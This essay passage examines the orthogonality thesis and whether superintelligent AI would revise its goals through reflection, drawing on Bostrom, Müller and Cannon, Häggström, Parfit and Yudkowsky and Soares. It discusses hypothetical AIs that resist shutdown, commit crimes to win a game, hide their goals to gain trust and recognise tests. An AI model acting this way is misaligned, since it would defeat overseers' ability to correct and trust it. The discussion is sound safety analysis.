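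The blog post objects that Indy isn't the man Parfit described, because his preference depends on what pain is like for him, not on the date. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. The post's test is a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when he would be brainwashed into thinking it was Wednesday and would suffer as much as anyone else. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems sensible.

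The post seems to be right about Indy, but Street could defend the other man too. If he really doesn't care about Tuesdays, and this fits with everything else he values, her view implies that he has reason to choose the agony. As with the conviction that Caligula is mistaken, she could also try to debunk our sense that this is absurd, since creatures that ignored pain one day in seven would have left fewer descendants. Parfit could reply that the same argument would debunk almost every belief about reasons, including the belief that evidence gives us reason to believe things. He says in the interview that if we can't have reasons for caring, we should conclude that we can't have reasons for believing either.

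### Any goal at any level of intelligence

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, explain the name by imagining a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. If the thesis is true, almost every point is a possible agent. They take "almost" to exclude paradoxical goals, such as becoming less intelligent.

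If intelligence brought the power to judge ultimate ends and to act on that judgement, some combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible. A stupid agent could count grains of sand for its own sake, but a brilliant one couldn't. Hume would deny that intelligence brings this power, since he thought that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Bostrom says that Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis but that the thesis doesn't require it. He defines intelligence as, roughly, skill at instrumental reasoning, which an agent could use to pursue any goal.

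The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes its use as a claim about which agents are likely. A brilliant chemist could in principle care about nothing except doorknobs, but we can't infer from this how many chemists are like that. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more modest conclusion, that training a very intelligent system doesn't guarantee it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or "the objective moral good".

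*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper notes that classical decision theory starts from the same assumption. But an unrealistic agent can still be possible, so the criticism doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis. It does count against using the thesis to predict what actual AI systems will want.

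### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis) if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals. They object to how people use the thesis to argue that AI might wipe out humanity. As they reconstruct it, that argument combines the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this premise is true only of general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to reflect on goals. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

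Müller and Cannon's main example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary superintelligent system whose goal is to win at Go. An ordinary Go program is harmless because it has no information about the world beyond the board. AlphaGo+++ is dangerous only if it can reason beyond the game and work out, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this could never arrive at the thought "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They can find no principled way to separate the thoughts it could have from those it couldn't.

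Häggström replies that a thought can be accessible to an AI in the sense that the AI can consider it, or in the sense that the AI can conclude that it is true. A superintelligent AI could consider anything that people can. But more intelligence makes an agent *less* likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Suppose that for AlphaGo+++, "better" means "leads to more wins at Go". Then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. The AI can consider this claim, but it will reject it however long it reflects, because it reasons well.

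This explains how an agent can reflect on its goals and still judge everything by them. It also suggests where to draw Müller and Cannon's line, since the thoughts about robbing a bank and staying switched on all concern how to win. But the reply depends on what "better" means. Müller and Cannon could answer that people who wonder whether their goals are good aren't asking whether having those goals helps achieve them. Häggström recognises that a moral realist would want a meaning of "better" that doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

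Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. They say that someone raised to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, which is surely true. But the sand counter presumably also wants friends, interesting work and a good night's sleep, and could reject the counting because it interferes with these. Müller and Cannon themselves say that we often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another one. An AI with a single goal would have no other goal to weigh against it.

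They also compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, and general intelligence to an army general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general accepts the loss because she wants to win the war, so she has skilfully judged a means to that end. The example would support their case better if she had asked whether the war was worth winning.

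Häggström suggests a less flattering explanation. People are so flexible because we don't know clearly what our final goals are, or even whether we have any, so we try out different ones and are easily influenced. The fact that people change their goals is compatible with either explanation, so it doesn't show that intelligence is what lets them do it.

### Knowing that something is wrong without caring

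Suppose an objective moral truth forbids killing everyone to win at Go. Häggström points out that this alone wouldn't stop AlphaGo+++. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the truth, and discovering it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls these three claims together the Moral Realism Tall Order.

Someone could find each claim fairly plausible and still doubt the combination. Suppose you are 60% confident that there are objective moral truths. If there are, you are 70% confident that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if it could, you are 30% confident that the discovery would compel it to act:

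0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.126

This justifies only about 13% confidence that superintelligence would guarantee moral behaviour. Häggström is sceptical about the combination too, but he admits that if it held, it would undermine part of his own case. He had told Lindenfors that an AI that gave up paperclips for something worthier had never had the simple goal of maximising them. That answer assumed a superintelligent agent can have such a goal and keep it, which is part of what he was defending.

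Parfit is a realist about reasons, but he rejects the claim that believing we have a reason must motivate us. He was persuaded by Korsgaard's example of someone so depressed that she doesn't care about anything. She can still believe she has a reason to do something, perhaps because she will regret it later if she doesn't. Such beliefs usually do move us, and Parfit told Cogito that people who share his view can explain this by saying that most of us have a standing desire to do what we believe we have reason to do.

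An AI might lack that desire, and so might the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He could agree with Parfit's argument about Tuesdays in *Reasons and Persons* and still book the agonizing operation for a Tuesday. Parfit would call this irrational, but being intelligent wouldn't guarantee that the man cared. If Gregory were right that a desire just is a belief about reasons, the man couldn't believe he had a reason to avoid the agony without wanting to avoid it.

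A constructivist can distinguish moral reasons from the reasons a person has overall, as Street suggests, according to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013). If she is right, an ideally coherent Caligula might agree that torture is immoral and still have no reason, all things considered, to stop.

Müller and Cannon consider the possibility of an AI having moral insight without moral motivation. They think anyone who assumes this is possible would have to defend the assumption at length, and would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. But an AI that knew its goal was wrong and pursued it anyway would combine great intelligence with a terrible goal, and the thesis is that such a combination is possible. The assumption would therefore be a reason to accept the thesis even for general intelligence.

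### Contraception

When someone learns where a value came from, we can ask whether the origin is a reason to drop the value, and separately whether it is a reason to adopt the aim of whatever selected the value. These questions are easy to confuse, especially when the answer to both might be no.

Sofia, an evolutionary biologist, enjoys sex and uses contraception. She knows that selection gave people sexual desire because it led to children. She doesn't seem to be making a mistake. If her colleagues told her that she had misunderstood what sex was for, she could say that she understood it and wanted something else. *IABIED Book Review* uses contraception to illustrate how people can understand what selection favoured and still not pursue it, and also mentions sucralose, a sweetener that tastes good but has no calories.

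So knowing what selection favoured doesn't by itself give Sofia a reason to have more children. That leaves open whether the origin of her desire is a reason to want sex less. If she decided that it was and became celibate, she would have dropped the value without moving closer to what selection favoured. Similarly, an AI that learned to value bending metal might conclude that its goal was an accident of training and give it up, without wanting to make paperclips instead.

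It is hard to see why the intentions of an AI's designers should matter to the AI if it doesn't already care about them. The designers literally have aims and selection doesn't, which may seem to give the AI a stronger reason to adopt their aim than Sofia has to adopt selection's, but only an agent that already cared about the designers' intentions would seem to have such a reason. If the AI's ultimate goal were to do what its designers wanted, and it bent metal only because it thought they wanted bent metal, learning about its training would certainly change what it did, but not its ultimate goal. Daniel was in the same position when he gave money to the hospital because he thought that was right.

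The contraception example is good evidence that an AI could understand what its designers intended and still not want it. People sometimes also conclude from it that the AI would have no reason to give up the goal it has, but the example isn't evidence for that.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to reflect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the book's online supplement, they ask whether such an AI might notice that its goals were defective and repair them. They think it would not, because it would use its current preferences to decide what to become.

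Suppose an AI wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, and also keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to treat the bad predictions as a flaw, since accurate predictions would help with almost any goal. But when it reflects on its desire for giant cheesecakes, it will see that the desire leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants. They compare this to loving your family or enjoying the sound of the ocean at night. You could ask why you are "trapped" in these preferences, but you probably don't want to escape them.

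This contrast between beliefs and desires resembles the familiar one but rests on a different reason. The AI corrects its beliefs because accuracy is useful to it, so it would have no such reason to correct a false belief about Waterloo that made no difference to its cheesecakes. The Humean argument is that an ultimate desire, unlike a belief, can't be mistaken. Someone could therefore accept Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about the cheesecakes and still think the desire for them was irrational.

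They also think reflection could remove values we would like an AI to keep. If training gave an AI something like curiosity but no fondness for being curious, it might replace the impulse with a calculation of how useful each piece of information would be. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another part of the supplement, adds that a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined won't necessarily become kinder. They think an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably won't want to care about it.

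The best objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument seems to come from their own concession that arguments sometimes persuade people to change goals that appeared to be final. Someone might at first see no reason to care about slavery, because the enslaved people don't belong to their tribe, and later decide that it matters. Yudkowsky and Soares say this seems to change whom the person ultimately cares about, not only their strategy or predictions. They also expect AIs to have tangled values and tangled ways of reflecting on them, as humans do.

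But the cheesecake example is about an AI whose goal is already definite. If an AI's values were as unsettled as ours, they might not determine which of them it should endorse, and an argument about what matters could affect what it ended up wanting. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that decision theory can represent an agent that is uncertain about its own utilities. Such an agent would have reason to look for evidence about what it values, as Claire did when she woke up wanting to live on an island.

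Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this makes an AI's eventual values harder to predict, but no more likely to be kind. An AI would settle conflicts between its drives by using its other drives, which might be just as strange. They also say they know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a thought they had one particular day at about age six, and who might have turned out differently without it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reflection would guarantee good values. A Humean could add that the person who changed their mind about slavery already had some compassion for the argument to appeal to.

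The objection is stronger against their claim that preferences that start out alien will "very likely" end up alien. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, treats the changes in an AI's goal as a path that may eventually settle on a stable goal. It could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but on only one if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. There might also be a moderate number of stable goals, in which case many agents would move away from the goals they started with. The cheesecake example shows at most that one strange goal could be stable, not how many others are.

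### What a language model's answers can show

It might seem that we could test these predictions by telling a language model how its training was meant to shape its values and seeing how it responds, as Chappell did with Claude.

A model's answers are weak evidence about what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares report that in the summer of 2025 they asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. It replied that it would like to remember earlier conversations and understand emotion better. They put little weight on this reply because language models will also say that they are hungry or that they met someone on holiday ten years ago.

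*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o said it would not consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This counts against the idea that a very capable system would interpret its instructions in a crudely literal way. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to understand what people meant by its instructions. They doubt that it would care, and an answer to a hypothetical question can't show whether it would.

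A more direct test would give some copies of a model a true account of how training produced one of its values, give other copies no such account, and compare their choices in cases where that value matters. Even if the informed copies behaved differently, they might not have revised an ultimate preference. They might have learned to go along with whatever a user seemed to suggest, or have stopped believing that the behaviour helped with some further goal. If they behaved as before, they might still have changed what they valued but had another reason to act the same way.

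A system's behaviour can fit more than one ultimate goal even if the system isn't hiding anything. *IABIED Book Review* describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so an AI that had learned to reach the coin would have behaved just like one that had learned to reach the end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected the coin.

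A capable system could also have a reason to hide its goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by telling us. Suppose a model that cared about people would say so with probability 0.95, while a model that wanted something else, but needed people to trust it, would claim to care about them with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.06, so if you were 50% confident that a model cared about people, hearing it say so should raise your confidence to just over 51%.

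To learn more, we would need a situation in which the two models would behave differently, just as moving the coin in CoinRun made different goals lead to different behaviour. That is harder to arrange for a system that might recognise the test and know what its designers hope to see.
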